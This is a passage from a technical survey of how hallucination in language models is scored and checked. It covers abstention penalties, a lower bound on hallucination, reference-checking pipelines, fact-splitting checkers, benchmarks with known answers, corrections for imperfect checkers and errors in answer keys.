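which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right is then worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 points on average. At 90% it is worth nothing, and at 80% it loses a full point. (For t = 0.75 the preprint prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

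With t = 0.9, the model with 38 right answers and 4 errors scores 38 − 36 = 2 points. If it had guessed on the other 58 questions and got 8 right, its accuracy would have risen from 38% to 46%, but its score would have fallen to 46 − 486 = −440.

A total above zero means that more than a share t of the attempted answers were right. To limit errors to 5% of attempted answers, an evaluator would therefore set t to 0.95 and the penalty to 19. The same model would then fail with −38 points. A positive total doesn't guarantee high coverage, though, since a model with one right answer and 99 refusals also scores above zero.

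Wei and colleagues had already suggested penalizing errors on SimpleQA, and noted that none of the models they tested in 2024 would score above zero with a penalty of 9. The Omniscience Index in effect uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Jackson and colleagues tell models that abstaining is better than answering wrongly, and Kalai and colleagues would also tell them how much better. Kalai and colleagues also want developers to add such targets to the mainstream benchmarks they already compete on, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore.

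The scheme extends to lists if the evaluator deducts the penalty for each invented item and gives 0 for an empty or unresolved position. In the previous section, query A had four verified items and one fabrication, B had three verified items and one fabrication, and C had two verified items and nothing else. With t = 0.5 they score 3, 2 and 2. With t = 0.9 they score −5, −6 and 2, so C, the short answer without a fabrication, now scores highest. The 2025 preprint treats a long response with one or more falsehoods as a single error, though Kalai and colleagues grant that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for such responses.

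### Do models follow a stated target?

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal on all of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each model with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. They expressed the target in the prompts as partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty.

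The safeguard lowered plain accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5 and from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro. When scoring included a 1-point penalty and the prompt stated the rule, the safeguard raised scores from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5 and from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro.

The penalty had this effect even when the prompt did not mention it. In that case, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Without the safeguard, telling GPT-5 about the penalty raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18, so it adjusted its behaviour to the rule. This adjustment was not enough at penalties of 3 and 9 points, where all four models scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by refusing every question.

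Kalai and colleagues raise the main objections themselves. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. A model might abstain properly under a stated rule and guess freely without one. The choice of t is also somewhat arbitrary, because the right penalty depends on the harm an error would do. A wrong capacity limit for a lift is more dangerous than an invented expansion of an acronym, which is usually harmless. Three grades also can't record hedges such as "I would guess" or distinguish small mistakes from large ones.

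The first objection is the most serious for a gate, because a system could pass by following instructions about scoring well and then invent references for a student who gives no such instructions. An evaluator can check for this by running the same questions with and without the stated target.

Models seem to have their own confidence thresholds for answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave GPT-4o multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain and no stated threshold. GPT-4o's measured confidence predicted when it would abstain, and at a confidence of about 77% the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. GPT-4o is an old model, and multiple choice is easier to analyse than a list of references. But if other models have different thresholds, two systems with the same knowledge could have quite different hallucination rates on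 a test that leaves the stakes unstated.

Two other studies test whether models act on the numbers they are given. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tells models the penalty but not the threshold it implies, then compares each decision to answer or abstain with the model's reported confidence. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gives open models the same 75% rule in several forms, including a penalty for errors and partial credit for abstaining. A model that applies the threshold should behave the same way under all of them, whereas one that only becomes more cautious when it reads the word "penalized" would not, even if its hallucination rate fell.

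### A lower bound, and why abstaining escapes it

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves a lower bound on the hallucination rate of calibrated models, though people sometimes cite it as proof that language models will always hallucinate. The bound concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday.

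The proof assumes ideal training data: n documents, drawn independently, each with at most one such fact and no errors. The model generates text without a prompt. It is also calibrated, which here means that statements it generates with a given probability make up about that share of real text. Finally, a regularity assumption says that the facts missing from the training data are, on average, no easier to pick out than the false statements that resemble them. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data,

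hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n,

where M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n.

M matters because of the Good–Turing estimate, an old result in statistics. The share of observations that occur only once in a sample is a good estimate of the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the training facts appeared once, about 20% of the facts in further text would be new to the model. A calibrated model must assign about that much probability to statements absent from its training data. It has no way to separate the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that 20% is hallucination. With a million documents, the last term is only 0.007. The third term is negligible if false statements outnumber facts by a large enough factor.

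Kalai and Vempala do not think the bound explains invented references. Authors and publishers advertise their papers, so most titles should appear several times in the training data, and M should be low. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

Kalai and colleagues also warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. The 2025 preprint extends the bound to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know", but the extended bound still subtracts miscalibration. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise answers "I don't know". This system is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it declines far more often than its training text would suggest, so the bound doesn't imply that it must hallucinate. Developers already accept some miscalibration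 when they train models further to reduce hallucination. A system that is miscalibrated in this sense can still give users accurate estimates of its confidence.

The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a Hall@k of zero for a system that may abstain. Coverage is harder to achieve because a closed-book system can't reliably supply arbitrary facts that were missing from its training data. Such a system may be unable to meet a high coverage floor on obscure topics unless the evaluator allows search.

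## How is each returned item checked?

A checker can test whether a returned item exists, whether the system has described it correctly, and whether it supports the claim or meets the query. Most automatic checkers test only one or two of these, so an item that passes can still be useless to the person who asked for it.

### Existence, accuracy and support

Suppose a chatbot writes that one night without sleep halves a person's recall, and cites a paper as evidence. The paper is in the library catalogue, and the citation gives the correct authors, title and year. But the experiment measured reaction times, not memory, so the paper doesn't support the claim. A checker would have to read the paper to find this out.

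A DOI (digital object identifier), the permanent code for a publication, can also mislead a checker, because a model that doesn't know the right DOI may write a plausible one. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, describe Munin, a research assistant that answers questions using a research group's own library. They consider a DOI that belongs to a different, real paper more dangerous than one that leads nowhere, because the assistant will open the wrong paper and quote it accurately, and no automatic check will detect the error. A person would notice a wrong title but can't recognise a wrong DOI by sight.

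Accuracy is a matter of degree, and the pass rate depends heavily on how much of it the evaluator demands. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, took 104 papers from DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a vague description of each, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". The model had to return a full bibliographic entry. These are its results with ordinary web search, averaged over three runs:

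| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Complete and correct entry | 28.2% |
| Missing details or authors | 16.4% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% |
| A different paper | 18.6% |
| Not found | 30.1% |

Precision is 28% if the whole entry has to be right, 45% if it may be incomplete, and 51% if it may also contain wrong details. Checking only that each paper exists could give a precision of up to 70%, because the different papers may all be real. The wrong details were plausible inventions. For example, the model changed the author "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad" and made up page numbers when it couldn't find them.

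Szeider's remedy lets the model choose the paper but has a program copy the entry directly from DBLP. This raised the share of complete and correct entries to 82.7% and eliminated wrong details. The model still chose a different paper 15.7% of the time, which Szeider blames on ambiguous requests such as "Chaki ieee25", which can match several papers.

### Looking up references in a database

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, had four models write short academic texts with reference lists, without search, and checked all 17,443 references automatically. Their program works in four steps:

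1. It splits each reference into title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year and DOI.
2. It looks up the DOI in Crossref, a registry of publications, and searches for the title in both Crossref and Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. Each title search returns up to five candidates.
3. It scores how well each candidate matches the reference.
4. It labels the reference "existing" if the score is at least 0.85, "unresolved" if it is between 0.60 and 0.85, and "fabricated" if it is below 0.60 or the searches found no candidate.

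The score is

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v,

where t is the similarity of the titles, a the overlap in authors' surnames, and v the similarity of the venues, all between 0 and 1. The value of y is 1 if the years agree, 0.5 if they differ by one, and 0 otherwise.

This score mixes whether a reference exists with how accurately it is cited. A reference with the right title, authors and venue but a year that is off by three scores 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.85, just enough to count as existing. One with the right title, venue and year but entirely wrong authors scores 0.80 and is labelled unresolved. An invented paper can get the same label if, for example, its title is 70% similar to a real paper's and it shares half the surnames and the year, which scores 0.42 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.67.

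The models answered 144 questions, 24 in each of six groups of subjects, under five sets of instructions:

- *baseline*: one paragraph with five references
- *temporal*: five references from a stated range of years
- *survey*: an overview of three or four approaches, with eight references
- *non-disclosure*: five references, and an instruction not to claim access to memorised training documents
- *combined*: all three constraints, with eight references

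The table gives the share of existing references, followed by the share of fabricated ones. The rest were unresolved.

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5-14B | LLaMA 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1% / 15.7% | 23.5% / 28.1% | 9.0% / 44.2% | 6.8% / 36.9% |
| Temporal | 11.9% / 34.7% | 1.9% / 45.1% | 1.4% / 45.5% | 1.1% / 39.4% |
| Survey | 47.5% / 16.1% | 20.3% / 30.2% | 2.0% / 54.7% | 3.8% / 43.6% |
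| Non-disclosure | 34.9% / 16.5% | 17.5% / 31.7% | 7.8% / 41.0% | 4.5% / 39.8% |
| Combined | 10.6% / 35.9% | 0.5% / 45.2% | 0.1% / 50.7% | 0.8% / 38.6% |

Limiting references to a range of years hurt both commercial models' results far more than either of the other single constraints. All the ranges ended in 2025 and typically covered five years, because Zhao and colleagues wanted to test recent literature, which models know least well. At most 2.6% of references fell outside the range, so a program that only checked dates and formatting would have found almost nothing wrong.

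The survey instructions helped Claude Sonnet, perhaps because it could name enough real papers to fill a longer list, but they hurt the two small open models. The non-disclosure instruction had little effect on the share of existing references, but it led models, especially LLaMA, to leave out DOIs, which makes references harder to confirm.

Because 36% to 61% of references are unresolved, the choice of formula greatly affects the hallucination rate. Claude Sonnet's baseline lists of five have a VRP@5 of 0.38 if a reference only has to exist to pass. Their Hall@5 is 0.16 if fabricated references are counted directly, and 0.62 by Chojecki's subtraction (1 − 0.38).

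To validate the labels, Zhao and colleagues looked up 100 of the references by hand in Google Scholar and DBLP:

| Program's label | Existing by hand | Unresolved by hand | Fabricated by hand | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Unresolved | 4 | 15 | 16 | 0.43 |
| Fabricated | 2 | 2 | 29 | 0.88 |

Precision here is the share of the program's labels that the hand check confirmed. The label "existing" was almost always right, and "fabricated" was usually right. But of the 35 "unresolved" references, nearly half were fabricated and only 4 were real papers, so dropping unresolved items from the calculation makes the system look more accurate than it is. If the same proportions held for Claude Sonnet's baseline references, its fabricated share would rise from 16% to 37%, though 35 references is a small sample for such a correction. Even the hand check left 18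 of the 100 references unresolved.

The program doesn't check whether a paper supports the text that cites it. Zhao and colleagues leave that for future work.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Checking whether a source supports a text usually requires units smaller than a sentence, because a sentence can be partly right. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checks each one against a chosen source. For example, "Jane Holt was a chemist born in Leeds in 1950" contains three atomic facts. If the source confirms her profession and birth year but gives York as her birthplace, it supports two of the three.

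A text's score is the fraction of its facts that are supported. A model's score is the average over its texts, excluding prompts it declined. "Supported" only means supported by the chosen source, here English Wikipedia. The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues tested it on biographies because these assumptions are reasonable there.

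Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people, at a cost of about $4 per biography. They marked each fact as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. The share of supported facts was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT, and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which had a search engine. About 12% of PerplexityAI's facts were unsupported and about 16% were irrelevant. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

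A language model can do this work more cheaply. It splits the text into facts, a search program finds Wikipedia passages for each one, and a model judges whether the fact is true given those passages. The model needs the passages to judge accurately. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's facts from memory, it estimated a score of 82%, while the human score was 42.5%. With passages, the best version of the checker for each system came within two percentage points of the human score, although no single version was best for all three systems. Errors on individual facts can cancel out in an average, so a close match doesn't mean that the individual judgments were reliable.

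SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, follows a similar procedure with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It can therefore check claims that Wikipedia doesn't cover, but its evidence can change when the search results do.

ALCE, a benchmark from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), tests whether the passages an answer cites support its claims. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) defines citation recall as the share of sentences that follow from their cited passages, and citation precision as the share of citations that help support their sentences. The judge is a model trained to tell whether one text follows from another. It agreed with human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. It can wrongly label a passage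 "irrelevant" when the passage supports only part of a sentence. Human judges agreed with only 66.1% of its "irrelevant" labels.

ALCE also includes questions that call for a list of answers, and it scores these with measures close to precision and recall at k. Precision is the share of listed items that match the reference answers. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) explains that recall reaches 100% once the list contains five correct items, even if there are more reference answers.

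More recent systems keep the basic procedure but change parts of it. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore that also generates facts and then validates them. Other researchers have studied how to split the text into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer, but 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text. Claims that depend on context, such as "she won it twice", are no use as search queries.

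*ElementCheck* (2026) relies less on splitting, because the way a program splits a text can change the result and checking every fragment of a long answer takes a lot of computation. It bases its checks on the factual elements within each sentence.

Another change is to use a small specialised judge. Fischer and colleagues evaluated the assistant Munin by having MiniCheck, a model with under a billion parameters, compare each claim with the passages Munin had retrieved. MiniCheck looks at one passage at a time, so a claim that combines evidence from two papers fails. With the language model Qwen3.8, on average only 54% of the claims in an answer passed, although Munin's final answers were correct for 95% of the questions it attempted.

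Fischer and colleagues believe that most of the remaining claims combine several passages and are not inventions. They point out that in a separate test the assistant invented no citations to its own library, but this is weak evidence about claims without citations. They also report that in an earlier evaluation their logs omitted some of the passages the assistant had read, so MiniCheck couldn't find support for claims based on them. As a result, the assistant falsely appeared to be no better grounded than a much simpler retrieval system in three separate runs.

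### Tests with answers known in advance

RIKER, the benchmark from the company Kamiwaza AI in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, uses invented facts, so the evaluator doesn't have to look them up. A program fills a database with fictitious people, properties and contracts, then uses templates to turn the records into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same sales agent can appear in all three kinds of document. Because the questions come from the same database, a program can score the answers without a human or model judge. The database also contains the full answer to a request such as "list all of this landlord's tenants", so recall is as easy to calculate as precision.

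Some questions have no answer. They may ask about a person or company that the documents never mention, with a name as plausible as the real ones, or about a detail that a document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. Any specific answer to such a question is a fabrication, as is any specific answer to Bang and colleagues' questions about animals that don't exist.

To examine fabrication more closely, the benchmark's developer gave ten models four sets of 300 questions, half of them answerable, with all the documents in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly answered 95.1% of the answerable questions but fabricated answers to 17.3% of the unanswerable ones. GLM-4.5 did slightly better on the answerable questions, at 96.7%, and fabricated answers to only 2.1% of the unanswerable ones.

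The three models worst at finding facts also fabricated the most, at 39% to 55%, so the paper's conclusion that skill at finding facts does not predict resistance to fabrication is too strong. But the seven models that got more than 90% of the answerable questions right had fabrication rates from 2% to 20%, so a model that is good at finding facts can still fabricate often. An evaluator has to include unanswerable questions to find out whether it does.

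The fabrication rate also depends on the length of the documents. GLM-4.6 fabricated answers to 10.2% of the unanswerable questions when the documents totaled about 32,000 tokens, and to 78.6% at 200,000. A test on short documents may therefore greatly underestimate the rate on long ones.

The developer can generate new documents for every test, which prevents models from memorising the answers. When he did this for four models, the overall scores of the two strongest varied by only 1.5 percentage points across four sets of documents. But these artificial documents were tidier than real ones, with no scanning errors or contradictions between them.

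Munin's developers withheld real papers. They chose 50 questions that each depended on a single paper in the library and asked each question twice, once with the full library and once with the 49 source papers removed. They turned off web access so the assistant couldn't find the missing papers online. The table covers only the questions that the assistant answered correctly when the source paper was present.

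| Model | Correct with the paper | Abstained without it | Still correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 32 | 28 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 16 | 2 | 0 |

The scoring program couldn't classify the other two answers from gpt-oss-20b. The assistant abstained on 80% to 89% of these questions, but the counts are too small to rank the models. The answers that stayed correct may have come from related papers in the library or from the model's parameters.

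Withholding a document only works if the assistant has no other way to find it. After designing the test, Fischer and colleagues added a second search index of short extracts from the papers. Until they noticed the problem, the assistant could still find the withheld papers there.

They also asked the assistant about 100 papers that don't exist, this time with web search on. They identified 80 by a DOI that Crossref confirmed was unassigned, and 20 by title and claim. The assistant refused 98% of the requests with Qwen3.6, all of them with Qwen3.8, and at least 72% with gpt-oss-20b, which often stopped without giving any answer. With all three models, it never cited a paper from its own library in response. That count only includes DOIs that belong to papers in the library, so it would have missed an invented DOI that matched none of them.

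### Why some items resist checking

No database of publications is complete, and Crossref and Semantic Scholar both lack some preprints, workshop papers and articles from regional journals. Zhao and colleagues' program labels a reference "fabricated" if it finds nothing similar, so a real paper in an obscure journal may get that label. An invented paper with a familiar-sounding title is labeled "unresolved" instead. Searching more databases would help the program find obscure papers, and Zhao and colleagues suggest adding DBLP and OpenAlex, another index of academic work.

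Reworded titles are hard to check even when the real paper is well indexed. Zhao and colleagues found titles that closely paraphrased real ones but were too different to reach the 0.85 threshold. In these cases, the checker can't tell from the reference alone whether the model meant the real paper and got its title wrong, or invented a new one. Author names may not help, since models also combine the surnames of real researchers in a field into author lists that belong to no paper.

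An answer key needs a date because facts may change before the test, as when someone leaves office. A preprint and its published version can have different DOIs, so a checker that compares only DOIs could credit a system twice for the same work. To prevent this, Munin also compares titles and other identifiers.

Reference sources can also be wrong or disagree. While repairing the author names in their library, Fischer and colleagues found that a major scholarly database returned the wrong authors for 3 of 16 test records. A model that named the right authors would fail a check against such a record. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article whose text mentioned several awards for a film producer's work on *Kick*, while a table in the same article listed one. The text was wrong, but a checker that retrieved only the text would have accepted the false claim.

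Many claims leave no public record. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found that seven were errors they could establish only by reading a whole Wikipedia page, often because the page didn't mention something it should have mentioned if true. One such claim was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charities. His page mentions no donations, but he may well have made some. Another five were subjective, such as praise for an actor copied from a newspaper, and no source could confirm or refute them. FActScore has no "unresolved" label, so all twelve counted as failures.

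## How far can an imperfect checker distort the score?

A checker that judges 95% of items correctly can still turn a true hallucination rate of 4.9% into a measured 8%, which would make the system fail a 5% gate. An evaluator can correct the figure using estimates of how often the checker errs in each direction, but a small error in those estimates can push the result back over 5%.

### Missed inventions and false alarms

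A checker can clear a hallucinated item or flag a sound one. Its *sensitivity* is the share of hallucinated items it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of sound items it clears.

Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.96 checks 1,000 references, of which 49 (4.9%) are invented. It flags 42 of the invented references and 38 of the 951 sound ones, for a total of 80, or 8% of all references. Almost half of the flags are false alarms, because sound references greatly outnumber invented ones and the checker wrongly flags 4% of them.

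In general, if h is the true hallucination rate,

observed rate = sensitivity × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h).

The first term is the inventions caught and the second is the false alarms. Solving for h gives

h = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.08 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.04/0.81, or about 4.9%. The system fails a 5% gate on the raw rate of 8% but passes on the corrected rate.

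Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation. The version in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes the judge does better than random guessing. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the checker flags sound and hallucinated items at the same rate. The denominator is then zero, and the flags contain no information about the true rate.

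The raw score is too high when hallucinations are rare and too low when they are common. Lee and colleagues derive the true rate at which the two kinds of error cancel, which for this checker is 0.04/(0.15 + 0.04), or 21%. At a true rate of 40% the raw score would be 36%, and at a true rate of zero it would still be 4%. An evaluator who applies a 5% limit to this checker's raw scores is therefore requiring a true rate of about 1.2% or less.

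### Uncertainty in the two error rates

Evaluators rarely know a checker's sensitivity and specificity exactly. The table gives the corrected rate for an observed 8% under slightly different values.

| Sensitivity | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.96 | Specificity 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| 0.85 | 3.8% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| 0.90 | 3.5% | 4.7% | 5.7% |

Changing specificity by one percentage point shifts the result by more than a point, while changing sensitivity by five points shifts it by less than half a point in most cases. When most items are sound, the evaluator mainly needs to know how accurately the checker classifies sound items.

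Both rates have to come from a calibration set of hand-labelled items. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both this set and the test. If the calibration set has 100 hallucinated and 100 sound items, and the test is so large that its sampling error is negligible, the 95% interval around the corrected 4.9% runs from 0% to about 9%. Running the checker on more items wouldn't narrow it. With 1,000 sound items instead of 100, the interval runs from 3.4% to 6.4%, which still includes 5%.

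Labelling equal numbers of sound and hallucinated items is therefore wasteful. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample first, then using an unequal split. Under their approximate rule, the split here would be about six sound items per hallucinated one.

### Multiplying by precision and dividing by recall

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, use a related correction. They trained a detector to mark hallucinated tokens in long answers in 30 languages, then estimated each model's rate as

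hallucination rate = (detected tokens × precision) / (recall × all tokens).

Precision and recall here describe the detector, not the list that a system returns. Precision is the share of the detector's flags that are right, and recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of hallucinations that it flags. Multiplying the flagged rate by precision removes the expected false alarms, and dividing the result by recall adds back the hallucinations that the detector missed.

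For the 1,000 references, precision is 42/80, or 0.525, and 0.08 × 0.525 / 0.85 gives 4.9% again. The two corrections agree as long as precision is measured on material with the same share of hallucinations as the test.

A checker's precision changes with the share of references that are invented. On a set in which half are invented, the same checker would flag 85% of the invented references and 4% of the real ones, so its precision would be 0.85/0.89, or 0.955. An evaluator who used this value for the 1,000 references would get 0.08 × 0.955 / 0.85 = 9.0%, nearly twice the true rate. Sensitivity and specificity don't have this problem, because sensitivity is measured only on invented references and specificity only on real ones. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where a correction based on sensitivity and specificity stayed unbiased when the true rate shifted and several alternatives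 did not.

This matters for the multilingual study because Obaid ul Islam and colleagues measured precision and recall on answers into which GPT-4 had deliberately inserted errors. If the inserted errors are denser than natural ones, the measured precision is too high, and so are the hallucination rates estimated from it.

Human annotators marked the hallucinations in the same doctored answers in five languages to test whether GPT-4's labels could replace human ones. The detector did much worse against the human labels. In German, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 89.5% to 65.0%. The hallucination rates estimated using the two sets of labels still correlated strongly (r = 0.83), because the formula depends only on the ratio of precision to recall. This supports using GPT-4's labels in the other 25 languages. But both sets of labels cover the same doctored texts,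 so the correlation can't show whether the ratio holds for ordinary answers.

### How accurate are automatic checkers?

A sensitivity of 0.85 with a specificity of 0.96 would be good by the standards of published tests. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of automatic measure, from word overlap with a source to a GPT-4 judge, on four datasets and the output of 37 models. GPT-4 agreed best with human labels where they were available, with an average weighted F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for random guessing. A classifier trained on dialogue scored 0.74 to 0.83 on three dialogue datasets but only 0.49 and 0.53 on two others, so accuracy in one setting was a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere.

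Two of the measures seemed to do well on some datasets only because most of the responses were hallucinated and the measures flagged every response. Such a checker has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so the correction formula doesn't work for it. Kulkarni and colleagues also found that the measures correlated weakly with one another, and that several did not consistently improve as the tested models got larger.

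Many benchmarks for hallucination detectors contain errors that researchers asked a model to make. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) introduces AuthenHallu, a benchmark built from real conversations. Human annotators marked 251 (31.4%) of its 800 query-response pairs as hallucinated. Six open models then judged each response without search or examples. The table shows three of them, with specificity and the measured rate calculated from the published precision and recall.

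| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Measured rate (true rate 31.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 72% | 61.7% | 42% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 65% | 83% | 63.9% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 92% | 38.5% | 14% |

Qwen-3-32B had the best F1 for single responses, 63.91%, and its measured hallucination rate is almost exactly right, but only because its 89 missed hallucinations and 94 false alarms nearly cancel at this base rate. If the true rate were 5%, the same detector would report about 19%. Gemma-3-27B has nearly the same F1 but would overstate the rate by a third, so F1 alone is a poor guide to how far a checker will distort a hallucination rate.

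Checkers with search tools can do better. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how well checkers could find false citations in excerpts from legal documents. They took 1,000 excerpts from US appellate briefs filed before 2022 and altered half of them, for example by changing a case name, a page number or a word in a quotation. They added 300 statements written by language models about what a court had decided, most of them wrong. The results below are for the 390 excerpts in the test set.

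| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 with legal and web search | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and search | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

GPT-5 with search flagged about twice as many errors as the excerpts contained (0.844/0.408 = 2.07), while Claude Code flagged about 17% too few. An evaluator counting raw flags could therefore get very different error rates for the same document, depending on the checker.

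Sensitivity also varied with the type of error. Most of the checkers with search found over 80% of the nonexistent cases, but GPT-5 found only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Many page numbers are available only in commercial databases. GPT-5 also ran out of its 30 permitted steps on 29.5% of excerpts, which explained more than a third of the misses that Liu and colleagues sampled. Sensitivity therefore depends partly on the step limit and database access. An overall sensitivity figure applies to another set of documents only if the mix of errors is similar.

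### Errors in the answer key

The tests above treat the reference labels as true, but those labels contain errors too. While checking the briefs, Liu and colleagues' system found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made before language models were in use. A benchmark that assumes every unaltered citation is right would count each of these findings as a false alarm.

Wei and colleagues estimated the error rate of SimpleQA's answer key by giving 1,000 of its questions to a third person, after two others had agreed on the answers. The automatic grader marked 56 of this person's answers wrong. They found that 15 of those were the grader's mistakes, 7 were incomplete answers, and 6 contradicted the source the person cited. The remaining 28 revealed problems with the questions or the key, so they put the benchmark's error rate at about 3%.

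Some of these questions were ambiguous, such as one asking for the distance between two cities without saying whether by road or by air. On others, reputable sources disagreed, as they do about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. Others had two right answers, as with John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which was at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

The estimate could be too low. It assumes that the grader never accepted a wrong answer, and it leaves out any error that all three people copied from the same page. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

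Errors in the answer key limit how low an accurate model's measured error rate can go. A model that knew every answer could still be marked wrong on up to about 3% of SimpleQA questions, enough to use up more than half the allowance at a 5% gate and to fail a 2% gate. Key errors can make up a larger share of the measured mistakes for better models. If a model's measured error rate is 5%, they could account for three of every five mistakes. A model can also score below 3% without being more accurate if it learned the same misconceptions as the key's writers, because it would get credit for them.

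For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions and corrected part of the answer key. They removed most of the discarded questions for reasons other than errors in the key, including repetition (119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded), publishers' restrictions on site use, and an imbalance of topics. They then checked the answers to the remaining 1,218 questions against the cited pages and the answers of models with search. They removed 101 non-numerical questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources, and 44 numerical ones whose sources differed by more than 5%. They also corrected some answers and links, and fixed dates that were more or less precise than the question required.

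The 145 removals are 12% of the 1,218 questions, far more than Wei and colleagues' 3%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because when Haas and colleagues chose among similar questions, they preferred one on which three leading models had all been marked wrong. That favours questions with a wrong answer key, since a correct answer to those is marked wrong.

Haas and colleagues also replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges. The key gives the longitude of Lilongwe as 33.7738, for example, but any answer from 33.7586 to 33.8022 now counts as correct. With no change to the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 54.0% on the 1,218 questions to 56.5% after the removals and 58.4% with the ranges. It then fell to 55.6% because they dropped 73 questions that all the leading models could answer. The repairs raised the score by 4.4 points, but the final score is only 1.6 points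 above the original.

A grader can make mistakes even when the answer key is correct. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on only two. Haas and colleagues looked for harder cases by grading each response ten times with high randomness. The grades varied most for approximate numbers, right answers with extra information, claims that the information didn't exist, and partial refusals.

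Evaluators can make similar repairs to the benchmarks they use to test checkers. For *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), four language models flagged suspect labels in fact-checking datasets, and five of the researchers reviewed them by hand, correcting the wrong labels and moving ambiguous items to a separate dataset.

### Bounds from unresolved items

The correction formula assumes that the checker gives a verdict on every item. When some items remain unresolved, the evaluator can calculate how much they could change the score. Suppose a checker finds 40 of 1,000 references hallucinated and can't resolve another 30.

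| Unresolved items count as | Calculation | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 40/1,000 | 4.0% (lower bound) |
| Missing | 40/970 | 4.1% (a guess) |
| Hallucinated | 70/1,000 | 7.0% (upper bound) |

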